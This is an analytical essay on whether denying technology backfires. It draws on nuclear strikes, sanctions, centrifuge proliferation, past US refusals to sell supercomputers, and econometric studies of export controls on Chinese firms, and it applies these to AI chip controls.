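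They found that the peacetime attacks delayed the target only modestly. The wartime attacks did less, often because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann gives examples of both in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set back production by a few months. In 1991, American aircraft missed many of their targets in Iraq and didn't bomb other facilities because nobody had found them.

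The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very little evidence. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two such attacks since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. They point out that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program after the Osirak raid, which was a real loss for Iraq, but historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb at all. The wartime attacks aren't independent tests, since several hit the same plant. In Fuhrmann's survey, all the attacks on states without nuclear weapons targeted the programs of just four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

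None of those four is known to have built a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann also describes plans to attack China, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea that were never carried out, and all five countries built one. This is not strong evidence that bombing works, because the two groups differed in other ways. Germany and Iraq lost wars to countries that then dismantled their programs. The United States spared China and North Korea partly because it expected a war with either to be too damaging, and a country that is dangerous to attack may also be good at building nuclear weapons. Attackers also prefer programs that depend on a single building, as Iraq's and Syria's did, and such programs are usually at an early stage.

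Kreps and Fuhrmann find it paradoxical that the strikes which delayed a program came long before it posed an imminent threat, when international law gives the attacker the least justification. An early strike is also the most likely to backfire, because a nearly dormant program can easily exceed its earlier pace.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought that an attack on Iran was unlikely to work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones and had enough experts to rebuild fairly quickly. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 have not confirmed this so far, since Iran is not known to have a working enrichment plant. But the attackers carried out a second campaign, which did not happen in any of the earlier peacetime cases.

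### Sanctions as a threat

Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programs that are already under way. The political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 such cases and judged that sanctions succeeded in 3, according to a discussion of his book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*). The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions' poor record against existing programs is misleading because they work mainly by deterring countries from starting one. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish countries that took certain steps towards a bomb. Governments that relied heavily on American trade, aid or troops then had good reason not to start. Those that started anyway were mostly "insulated, inward-looking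 regimes" with little to lose. Sanctions rarely stopped them, since they had expected to be sanctioned when they began.

Suppose 30 governments want a bomb. Twenty depend on the United States and would each spend 1 unit a year on a program, while ten are insulated and more determined and would each spend 4. The United States then credibly threatens sanctions. Eighteen of the dependent governments drop the idea. The other two mistake the threat for a bluff and give up as soon as the sanctions arrive.

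| | No threat | Credible threat |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent governments that start | 20 | 2 |
| Insulated governments that start | 10 | 10 |
| Average yearly spending per program started | 2 | 3.5 |
| Programs that stop under sanctions | 0 | 2 |
| Programs that carry on | 30 | 10 |

In this example, the policy eliminated two thirds of the programs, but someone who looked only at the sanctioned programs would conclude that sanctions worked in 2 cases out of 12. The example also produces a false sign of backfire. Average spending per program is 75 per cent higher than it would have been without the threat, only because the half-hearted governments dropped out. No government raised its budget.

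Nicholas Miller of Brown University supports his argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both depended on American protection and gave up their bomb programs under pressure. This fits the theory because they had started before the new laws, when they had less reason to expect punishment. Miller adds that nearly a dozen countries began bomb programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

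But other measures against proliferation began in the same years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers Saunders and colleagues brought together, notes that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s to restrict sales. Miller found much the same pattern after accounting for which countries had joined the treaty, but the effect of threatened sanctions is harder to separate from that of the new limits on supply, because both applied to nearly everyone at once. I am therefore fairly confident that American policy as a whole discouraged dependent countries, but less confident about how much sanctions achieved by themselves.

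A sanctioned program that continues may still lose years, so Miller's 19 failures don't show whether sanctions made those programs faster or slower. The threat of sanctions also works only if states that limit their programs avoid punishment. CNAS (2019), a Washington research institute, warned that sanctions would become less useful against proliferation because the United States had punished Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea even when they took steps to limit their programs.

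### How centrifuges became easy to build

The United States began denying other countries centrifuges long before most of those countries could have used them. In 1954 it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling some to Brazil (National Security Archive, 2015). Building centrifuges from scratch looked hard at the time. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early Union Carbide study that estimated how long different countries would need to reach a bomb with centrifuges. The estimates were about 5 years for an industrial country such as Sweden, about 6.5 for a partly industrial one such as Brazil, and about 8 for one with little industry, such as Egypt, which would also need help from an industrial country.

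Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He studied the history of about twenty centrifuge programs, and his team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (his account is in MIT News' *3 Questions*). Most of the programs managed without much outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries needed only minimal technical and human resources, while Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 of 20 that built enrichment plants without outside help.

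*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp on how much less labor and space enrichment came to need. The American enrichment plant of the 1940s employed 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

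Kemp's explanation is that the technology stayed the same while countries got better at engineering. A centrifuge from the 1960s can still enrich uranium for a bomb, and ordinary machine tools have long been good enough to make such a centrifuge. He thinks the technical barrier had disappeared by the end of the 1980s and that governments should now concentrate on why countries want the bomb.

Kemp argues that supply controls have stopped working. A backfire is more plausible when a country didn't need the blocked imports, but Kemp doesn't claim that one has happened. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes that Kemp still sees some value in controls because they force countries to find and fix problems for themselves and make high-performance centrifuges harder to build.

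Kemp's sample includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Their success is good evidence that centrifuges are simple, but much weaker evidence about how long a poor dictatorship would need to build them in secret and then turn the enriched uranium into a weapon.

### Why so many programs still failed

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) found that recent nuclear weapons programs have succeeded less often and more slowly than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if bombs had become easier to build.

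| Program began | Programs | Built a bomb | Average time for those that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Hymans blames bad management. He argues that scientists work best when their leaders set a goal, fund it and leave them alone, but many of the later programs belonged to rulers who interfered constantly. Saddam Hussein, for example, put his son-in-law in charge of failing scientists, although this happened to help. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans criticises the belief that the bomb is now so easy to build that its spread is inevitable. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) finds support for his view in the histories of Iraq, Yugoslavia and Argentina.

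However, the table can't show that management was the main cause, because the countries in the second row differ in kind from those in the first. If Miller is right, the threat of sanctions deterred well-run states with close ties to the United States, which could have built a bomb quickly. Most of the remaining countries would then have been isolated dictatorships, and the average time would have risen even if no country's management had got worse. Export controls also tightened after India's nuclear test in 1974, which may account for some of the delay.

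Kemp agrees with Hymans that a country has to know how to run a research program, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries that didn't. He also accepts that export controls can make such weaknesses worse. Iraq's centrifuge program, for example, began in the summer of 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped it build a version of an old European design, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* in Physics Today. Tighter control of those engineers and their drawings might have delayed the program by years.

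Foreign help can also slow a program down. Montgomery argues this in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* about Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Its long rotor, made of several sections with flexible joints, shakes violently at certain speeds it has to pass through. Pakistan had been planning a short, simple rotor that avoids this problem, but dropped it for Khan's. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed the simple kind themselves took an average of two.

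Iran and Libya ran into the same difficulties. All the buyers needed the same unusual parts, so intelligence agencies also learned what to look for, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed nuclear proliferation.

If so, better security at Urenco might have sped up Pakistan's program. Without the stolen plans, Pakistan would have had to continue with its simpler machine and might have had enriched uranium sooner. But the comparison between six years and two involves different countries, and Montgomery himself stresses that Pakistan had little industry, which would have slowed a simple design too. North Korea did better with Khan's technology. It chose a superior Pakistani model and was probably making the parts at home by 2009, although it had used plutonium for its first test in 2006.

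### Britain and China after their patrons refused

Two of Hymans's seven early successes, Britain and China, built their bombs after a more advanced ally had stopped helping them. People sometimes cite them as proof that denying a country help makes it work harder, so it matters whether each had already decided to build a bomb when the help ended.

British scientists worked on the first American bombs, and Winston Churchill believed Franklin Roosevelt had promised that the two countries would keep sharing what they learned. The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, made such sharing illegal. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952.

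Britain was already preparing to make the material for a bomb before the Act, having approved a plutonium reactor eight months earlier, in December 1945. A small group of ministers formally decided to build a bomb in January 1947, five months after the Act. The refusal may well have helped to settle the matter. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained about how his American counterpart had just talked to him when ministers discussed the cost of an enrichment plant in October 1946, and reportedly said that Britain needed the thing with a "bloody Union Jack" on top.

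The Act almost certainly slowed Britain's work. British scientists had to reconstruct much of the American design from what some of them remembered and solve other problems that the Americans had already solved. The main counterargument is that continued cooperation might have led to a deal in which the United States made bombs for both countries. Britain would then have had weapons sooner but might never have learned to make its own.

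China decided to develop nuclear weapons well before the Soviet Union cut off its help. Mao Zedong and his colleagues made the decision in January 1955, after American nuclear threats in the Korean War and during a confrontation over islands held by Taiwan. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised them a sample bomb and technical drawings. It told them in June 1959 that it would not deliver these, and withdrew its advisers in the summer of 1960. China tested a bomb in October 1964.

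The Chinese clearly resented the Soviet refusal. They named the project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and kept funding it through a famine. But they had to finish an enrichment plant without the engineers who had designed it, and work out for themselves how to build a weapon they had expected to receive as a sample. China would probably have had a bomb before 1964 if the Soviet Union had kept its promise. China also benefited greatly from earlier Soviet help, including much of the equipment for that plant, so its success is weak evidence of what a country can do without such help.

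### Which findings carry over to AI

Kemp's argument assumes that an old version of the technology is still good enough. A country that takes twenty years to master a 1960s centrifuge can still make a bomb with it, but if it takes twenty years to match today's best AI chips, its chips will be twenty years out of date. Controls can therefore keep a rival behind the frontier of AI long after they would have failed against centrifuges. They are less promising for permanently denying a rival a particular dangerous ability. If an AI model can already help someone design a weapon, better chips and methods will make an equally capable model cheaper to build every year, so Kemp's argument applies to that ability.

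Large targets are also easier to find. A centrifuge plant that runs on one diesel generator is easy to hide, but a large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and an advanced chip factory is very hard to conceal. Attackers who failed because they couldn't find their target would have less trouble with these. The destruction might matter less, though, because the owner of a trained model can copy its files to another site beforehand. Montgomery similarly argues that digital technologies in general are much harder to contain than physical equipment.

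The selection problem arises with any technology. The United States restricted chip sales to China because China was already ambitious and capable, so China's spending would look high compared with other countries' even if the controls had no effect. If the controls have deterred anyone, it is more likely to be smaller countries that depend on American chips, and their decisions not to risk that supply rarely make the news.

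Export controls did the most damage in countries like Libya and Iraq, whose mismanaged programs could barely use what they bought. These cases are a less useful guide to China. It has competing AI companies and decades of experience in manufacturing electronics, so it should recover from a given loss much faster. Even so, chipmaking relies heavily on what Montgomery calls tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers gain from practice and can't fully write down. With enough money, China could build a factory in a few years, but the people who run it may need much longer to learn how to make advanced chips reliably.

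## Countries that were refused computers

The closest precedents for chip controls are earlier refusals to sell powerful computers. Since the 1960s the United States has blocked several such sales, usually because it feared the buyer would use the machine to design nuclear weapons. In the best-known cases, the buyer also built its own computers, and people often credit the refusal for that.

| | What the US withheld | Domestic program | Best-known result |
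|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1965 | Control Data 6600 | Plan Calcul, from 1966 | Mid-range business computers |
| India, mid-1980s | Cray X-MP | C-DAC, from 1987 | PARAM 8000, 1991 |
| Soviet bloc, from about 1950 | Most advanced computers | Copies of IBM machines, from 1968 | Over 15,000 mainframes by 1998 |
| China, 2015 | Intel processors for Tianhe-2 | Sunway processors, in use since 2011 | TaihuLight, 2016 |

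Engineers rate such machines by how many calculations with decimal numbers they can do in a second. A megaflop is a million calculations a second, a gigaflop is a billion, and a petaflop is a million billion.

### France and the Plan Calcul

In April 1964 President Johnson ordered officials to stop American companies from helping France build a nuclear force outside NATO's control. The order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), covered any sale likely to significantly affect the force's "timing, quality or costs". France's Atomic Energy Commission wanted one of IBM's largest machines and the Control Data 6600, then the world's fastest computer at about 3 megaflops.

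*Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) puts the US refusal to sell computers to France in May 1965. *Will US Export Restrictions Work?* (Barry Eichengreen, Project Syndicate, 2025) gives 1964, which is probably too early. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied to a letter of 23 November 1964, he still hadn't decided whether blocking two computer sales would slow the French enough to justify interfering with trade (*Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*).

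The French government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966, partly because of the refusal and partly because the American company General Electric had bought Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964. According to Eichengreen, the plan called for more than a billion francs (about €1.5 billion today) in its first five years, half of it from the state. The government merged two French firms into a national champion, CII, but left out Bull, which had the most expertise.

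The plan included little effort to replace the refused machine. CII mainly aimed to build a range of mid-sized business computers. Its proposal for a very large computer, the P4, stayed vague, and the machine never appeared. Mounier-Kuhn rates CII's Iris 80 as comparable to a model in the range that IBM had announced in 1964.

CII also always faced competition in the market for large computers. In October 1966 the two governments agreed that the United States would sell advanced computers to the civil side of the Atomic Energy Commission but not to its weapons division. The civil side got a Control Data 6600 a year later and a large IBM computer in 1968. By 1969 France had 148 large computers, more than any other country in Europe. Washington narrowed its remaining conditions in 1971. President Nixon decided to require special assurances only for computers that could move more than 200 million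 bits a second internally, according to *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, which went to the departments concerned.

Most customers were free to buy American computers, so CII relied on the state. A history of the program, *Plan Calcul* (2022), finds that the government had meant to create an ordinary industry but ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. CII did sell a successful small computer, the Mitra 15. French factories eventually made nearly 8,000 of them, mostly for France. In 1975 the government gave up on a separate national champion and merged CII with Bull, which still had a large American shareholder.

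The refusal probably did little to delay the French hydrogen bomb. France tested one in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test, a longer gap than any earlier nuclear power had. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, Billaud and Journé (2008) blame the delay mainly on the defence ministry, which would not fund the research. Billaud ran the weapons laboratory at Limeil until 1966, and his team already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch.

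In June 1965, a month after the refusal, the head of Limeil's fusion research asked for all the laboratory's computing power to develop a new simulation. Billaud thought they needed an idea rather than a better simulation, and removed him. A colleague found the missing idea in April 1967. Billaud isn't a neutral witness, since he lost his job over the lack of progress. The idea also came from an odd result in a computer calculation, so more computing time might have produced it sooner. But there is no sign that the refusal made France work faster on the bomb. De Gaulle suddenly demanded one by 1968 because he had realised China would have one first.

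A decade after the refusal, France's weapons designers still wanted an American computer. In 1975, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the designers had ordered a Control Data 7600 through the company's French affiliate, although the ban on computers for weapons work was still in force. The next year, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Kissinger recommended approving the sale. He thought that a refusal wouldn't stop French weapons work but "may slow that process somewhat". He wrote that France's alternative was to combine several less advanced American computers that it already owned, and he didn't mention a French one.

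Eichengreen offers this history as a warning about chip controls on China, because the French got exemptions, made do with slightly older machines and built their bomb after only a brief delay. These are good reasons to think the denial was weak, but they aren't evidence that it backfired, and by his own account the Plan Calcul failed.

### India and the PARAM

In the mid-1980s, India asked for a Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, so its weather forecasters could predict the monsoon. American officials worried that India would use it for nuclear weapons and missiles, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. They turned down the two-processor model India wanted and, after long delays, approved a slower one with a single processor.

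In 1987 India started its own supercomputer program under a new organisation, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, attributes the decision largely to the delays over the Cray, along with a firm belief that India had the talent to build its own. India's National Aerospace Laboratories had begun work on a parallel computer the year before, but of the four programs, C-DAC's still most clearly resulted from an American refusal.

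C-DAC had about three years and 300 million rupees (around $23 million at the time). It couldn't make anything like Cray's processors, so it wired together up to 256 cheap ones, called transputers, from the British company Inmos. The resulting PARAM 8000 came out in 1991 with a theoretical peak of about 1 gigaflop, roughly twice that of the Cray India had first asked for.

That is impressive for the money, but Cray had launched the X-MP in 1982, and by 1991 the fastest American machine had a peak of about 30 gigaflops. A computer like the PARAM also gets near its peak only if programmers can split the job evenly among its processors, which is hard for many scientific problems. The PARAM came second among the machines that ran at a trade show in Zurich in 1990, not second in the world, as people often repeat.

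Some supporters of the refusal were as pleased with the PARAM as the Indians were. When a later Cray sale to India collapsed, Gary Milhollin, who ran an American research group opposed to nuclear proliferation, said, "The fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer vindicates our policy." According to the press report reprinted in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), he added that you needn't sell someone an assault rifle because he can make a pistol. Milhollin and an Indian minister celebrating self-sufficiency could both be right, because India could build its own computers and still have less capable ones.

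Cray returned to the Indian market in the mid-1990s with much better machines. By then C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad, according to India Environment Portal's copy of *Fray over Cray*. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, suspected that the Americans had come back to stop an Indian industry from developing. The original article in Down To Earth reports that C-DAC had lost several important engineers to Silicon Graphics, Cray's new owner. It also quotes a fear that once Indian buyers had Crays, they would neglect local work, and the United States would then refuse them the next model.

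C-DAC survived and still builds supercomputers, but it has relied mostly on foreign processors. In November 2025 India's fastest machine ranked 188th in the world, and its AI chips came from Nvidia. India had learned to assemble supercomputers, but other countries could still refuse to sell it the parts.

### The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM

The United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc for over forty years through a committee called CoCom. The embargo was never complete, because members could apply for exceptions and often competed for the business. The Office of the Historian's *Current Economic Developments* describes rival British and French requests to help Czechoslovakia make central processors, though the French applicant was mostly American-owned. A presidential directive released by the CIA ordered officials to simplify the processing of licences for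 computer exports.

Soviet engineers had built their first computer by 1951, so Western refusals did not start the Soviet computer effort. By the mid-1960s they had several good designs, but the machines could not run one another's software. In 1966 Soviet planners proposed a single compatible family of computers. They chose to base it on IBM's System/360, over the objections of some leading computer scientists who wanted to develop a Soviet design. The other communist countries joined under an agreement of December 1968. The engineers worked from smuggled machines, including a System/360 Model 40 brought in through Poland.

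The embargo explains why they had to copy IBM without its help, but it doesn't fully explain why they chose to copy IBM. Like them, companies in America, Britain and Japan were drawn to building IBM-compatible machines by the large stock of software that already existed for IBM's computers.

Copying produced a real industry, on a scale that neither France nor India matched. Bloc factories made more than 15,000 of these mainframes. Soviet accounts don't give a useful total cost because planners set the prices. But the first copies arrived in the early 1970s, about six years after IBM began delivering the originals. Some delay was unavoidable because copying requires an existing machine. Among the most powerful computers, the Soviet Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s had a lower peak speed than the first Cray, from 1976.

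The lag persisted with smaller machines. The East German company Robotron began copying the American MicroVAX II computer in 1986, a year after its release. Robotron began full production in 1990, just as East Germans became free to buy the original. Soviet-bloc chips were also hard to sell in the West, partly because their pins didn't fit Western equipment. Engineers had rounded the pin spacing from a tenth of an inch to 2.5 millimetres.

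Once imports arrived, most buyers preferred them, and production of the IBM copies dwindled until it stopped in 1998. The economy had also collapsed, so this is weak evidence that the factories couldn't have competed. But they had already had a captive market for two decades, much longer than a new industry should need. Because their customers had no alternative, the factories were under little pressure to improve, and they kept copying IBM and lagging behind it.

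### China, Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, saying it believed their machines were being used in work on nuclear explosives. One was the military university that built Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors and had been the world's top-ranked supercomputer since June 2013. In April it emerged that the department had refused Intel a licence to supply more processors to upgrade the machine to about 100 petaflops.

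Fourteen months later, China took first place again with a different machine. Sunway TaihuLight scored 93 petaflops, nearly three times as much as Tianhe-2, and all 40,960 of its processors were designed in China. It cost about 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million). Many people concluded that the Americans had provoked China into building its own chips.

Given the dates, TaihuLight would almost certainly have appeared in 2016 without the refusal. It takes years to design a new processor, manufacture tens of thousands of them and build a supercomputer around them. TaihuLight came from a separate team in another city, which had already put its own processors in a large supercomputer in 2011. The refusal may have helped that team get money for later machines.

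Tianhe-2 is a better test because it was the machine that was refused Intel's chips. Its builders had hoped to finish the upgrade around 2015 or 2016. They designed the Matrix-2000 to replace Intel's chip and finished about two years late. In June 2018 the upgraded machine scored 61 petaflops, half the new American leader's 122. The refusal led China to develop its own processor, but it did not backfire, because it also delayed the upgrade.

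TaihuLight's score also overstated how capable it was. The ranking uses Linpack, a test that mostly measures arithmetic speed. On HPCG, which depends much more on moving data to and from memory, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops in June 2016, while the three-year-old Tianhe-2 reached 0.58, because TaihuLight's designers had limited its memory. Scientists still did prize-winning work on it, but programs had to be heavily adapted to run well.

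Neither processor became a commercial rival to Intel's. In November 2017 China had 202 of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers, more than the United States, and Intel supplied the processors for nearly all of them. Chinese companies could still buy ordinary Intel chips, so they had no reason to buy Sunway's. The state kept paying for the program anyway because it wanted supercomputers that no foreign country could withhold. By 2021 the same team had reportedly built a machine about ten times as fast as TaihuLight.

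### How far the pattern goes

None of the four countries clearly got the computing power it wanted sooner because of the refusal. India is the strongest case, because it developed skills it might never have gained if the United States had sold it the Cray. But India could have had the Cray several years before it had the PARAM, and something better by 1991. The other three already had computer industries when the United States refused them, so it's easy to credit the refusal with work they would have done anyway.

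Building a showpiece supercomputer was also much easier than building a competitive computer industry. A government can order one machine, pay whatever it costs and assign its best engineers to it. A company that wants to sell thousands has to provide software and repairs, and win customers from its competitors. Having the world's top-ranked supercomputer is therefore weak evidence that a country has a lot of total computing power, which matters more for AI.

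Refusals probably lead to domestic programs less often than these cases suggest, because we tend to remember the ones that did. The United States also delayed supercomputer sales to Israeli universities for years, but no Israeli equivalent of India's PARAM supercomputer is well known.

These cases may also lead us to underestimate the effect of tighter controls. The United States mostly withheld finished machines or particular processors, and buyers could still get parts, older models or smuggled samples. France fell back on American computers, and India built the PARAM from British chips. The controls since 2022 also cover the tools for making chips, which leaves fewer such substitutes. But China today has far more money and engineers than any of the four countries had then.

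France needed a good idea and a moderately fast computer to build its bomb, so withholding the fastest computer made little difference. A developer training a large AI model benefits much more from each extra chip, and can't make up for a shortage with a single good idea.

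## Studies of firms hit by export controls

An export control usually affects hundreds or thousands of companies but not others much like them. Economists can compare the two groups, which was impossible in the cases of Iraq's reactor and India's Cray. Their results look contradictory. Chinese importers that lost access to certain American goods in 2007 did more research and filed more patents. But companies that the United States later put on its Entity List shrank, and one of the more careful studies finds that they also patented less.

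### The 2007 rule and the products it spared

In July 2006 the US Commerce Department proposed restricting sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses in 77 categories of the international customs code. After public objections, officials reviewed how useful each item was to a military, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 categories, and the rule took effect for the other 59 in June 2007.

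Exporters needed a licence only if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. But many American companies couldn't tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they stopped selling rather than risk prosecution.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rule's effect by comparing Chinese manufacturers that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with those that had imported only goods in the dropped categories, about 10,400 firms in all. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other.

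| Patents per year | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importers of controlled goods | 100 | 240 | +140 |
| Importers of dropped goods | 80 | 180 | +100 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +40 |

Patenting was rising all over China in these years, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the rule's effect, at 140 extra patents. Difference-in-differences subtracts the growth of the spared group, which leaves an estimated effect of 40. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can check this assumption directly, but research and patenting had followed similar paths in both groups before 2007, and officials had originally wanted to control all 77 categories.

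Liu and colleagues estimated the following changes among importers of controlled goods, relative to the spared group, in the years up to 2013.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
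| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Suppliers in other countries made up for only part of the loss. Private companies did most of the extra research, and much of it was unrelated to the controlled goods. This suggests the companies were trying to replace the imports and also changing their products and methods to manage without them.

The last two rows matter for any claim of backfire because the firms put in much more effort, but they sold slightly less and had less capital than they otherwise would have.

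### What could still bias the result

The officials chose which 18 categories to drop mainly by military usefulness, so the goods they kept on the list were probably more strategic. The largest group of goods still on the list was electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors. In February 2006 China had adopted a fifteen-year science plan that made high-end chips and chipmaking equipment national priorities. If money from that plan went more often to importers of controlled goods, the effect of a Chinese subsidy would look like an effect of the American rule.

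Liu and colleagues compared firms in the same county and year, and their results held when they allowed for state ownership, market concentration and tariffs. These checks would not fully remove the effect of a subsidy aimed at one kind of technology. When they paired each importer of controlled goods with a very similar firm, the patent results held, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which required complete records for every firm, gave estimates of similar size, but most were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, probably because the sample was much smaller.

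The estimated effect could instead be too small if some of the spared firms feared they would be next and started doing more research as a precaution.

The exact percentages deserve less trust than their direction. Many firms do no research in a given year, and a rise from nothing to something has no meaningful percentage. To get around this, Liu and colleagues used a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works at zero:

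$$\operatorname{arsinh}(x)=\ln\left(x+\sqrt{x^2+1}\right)$$

The economists Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth showed in 2024 that percentages calculated this way can depend on the units. Suppose the rule's only effect was that an extra 3.6 per cent of firms began spending 1 million yuan a year on research. The method would give an increase of about 69 per cent if spending were recorded in yuan, but 31 per cent if it were recorded in thousands of yuan.

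Liu and colleagues estimate that the rule raised the share of firms doing any research by 3.6 percentage points, which means that about one firm in 28 did research it would not otherwise have done. This is the safer number to use because it doesn't depend on units.

### Suppliers who started from almost nothing

The extra research by importers is only indirect evidence of indigenous substitution, because a firm can cope with losing an input without anyone in China learning to make it. So Liu and colleagues also studied the importers' Chinese suppliers in the industries that make the controlled goods. These suppliers' applications for related patents rose by 361 per cent relative to those of suppliers of the dropped goods, while their other patenting barely changed.

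These suppliers' related patent applications more than quadrupled, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per company per year, which implies that the average supplier had been filing about one every fifty years. Across the 1,321 suppliers in the study, the increase comes to roughly 90 extra applications a year.

The method used to identify suppliers may also exaggerate the effect. Tax records showing who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so the researchers took that year's suppliers and traced their activity back to 2000. A company that tried to replace an American product and failed was less likely to be selling to these importers in 2014 than one that succeeded. The same problem affects the suppliers of dropped goods, but probably less, because their American competitors had not withdrawn. The 361 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that some companies responded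 strongly than of how a typical company responded.

### Companies on the Entity List

The 2007 rule made certain goods hard to buy, whereas the Entity List cuts a named company off from nearly everything of American origin.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identifies 182 companies from the list in a worldwide patent database. It compares those added between 2013 and 2019 with Chinese companies in the same sector that had been patenting at a similar rate. Being added to the list reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality by giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often.

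Among listed companies, patenting fell after listing only at those that had worked with American inventors. These companies also named fewer Americans on their patents. Some listed companies without American partners began to patent more regularly. Even unlisted Chinese companies patented less if they had American partners and worked in the same field as a listed company. Losing colleagues therefore seems to have hurt research more than losing goods did, although the two losses are hard to separate because they often happened together.

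The decline was smaller for companies with more expertise of their own (the top tenth of patent holders in each industry) and in fields where China was already close to the American level.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, looked at company accounts instead of patents. They work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They find that being added to the Entity List cut a company's revenue by 58 per cent, its workforce by 33 per cent and its total assets by 36 per cent, and that most of these effects lasted. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so they conclude that it makes Chinese companies smaller but usually doesn't put them out of business.

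China probably lost much less than these companies did. Suppose a listed company and an unlisted rival each earn 100, and then the listed company loses customers to its rival, so it earns 70 and the rival earns 130. A difference-in-differences estimate would put the loss from listing at 60 per cent, but the industry as a whole has lost nothing. A listed company can also move its business to a new affiliate that isn't on the list, and Albertson and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how often this happens.

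The sample also limits what the study can show about survival. Of 1,227 Chinese companies on the list, only 149 had good enough accounts. Each needed three years of accounts after it was listed, so the sample excludes any company that collapsed sooner. The companies were fairly small, with average revenue of about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) and some 640 employees. Huawei's revenue was about a thousand times as large. It fell by 29 per cent in 2021, after the United States cut off the company's chip supply, but was close to its earlier peak by 2024.

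### Where the lost business went

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) used data on which companies supply which and found that Chinese companies under US controls replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones. The controlled companies' existing suppliers in other countries also earned more. One was the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits on chips. China bought more of its machines after the United States restricted American equipment. The Dutch government limited those sales only several years later, under American pressure.

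These new orders for domestic suppliers fit two of the other findings. Liu and colleagues found more patents among the suppliers of controlled goods. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in "upstream" fields, whose inventions the sanctioned fields draw on, and fell in "downstream" fields, which build on the sanctioned ones. The three studies used different data and examined mostly different export controls, so such controls probably help some Chinese suppliers even while they hurt the companies the United States is targeting.

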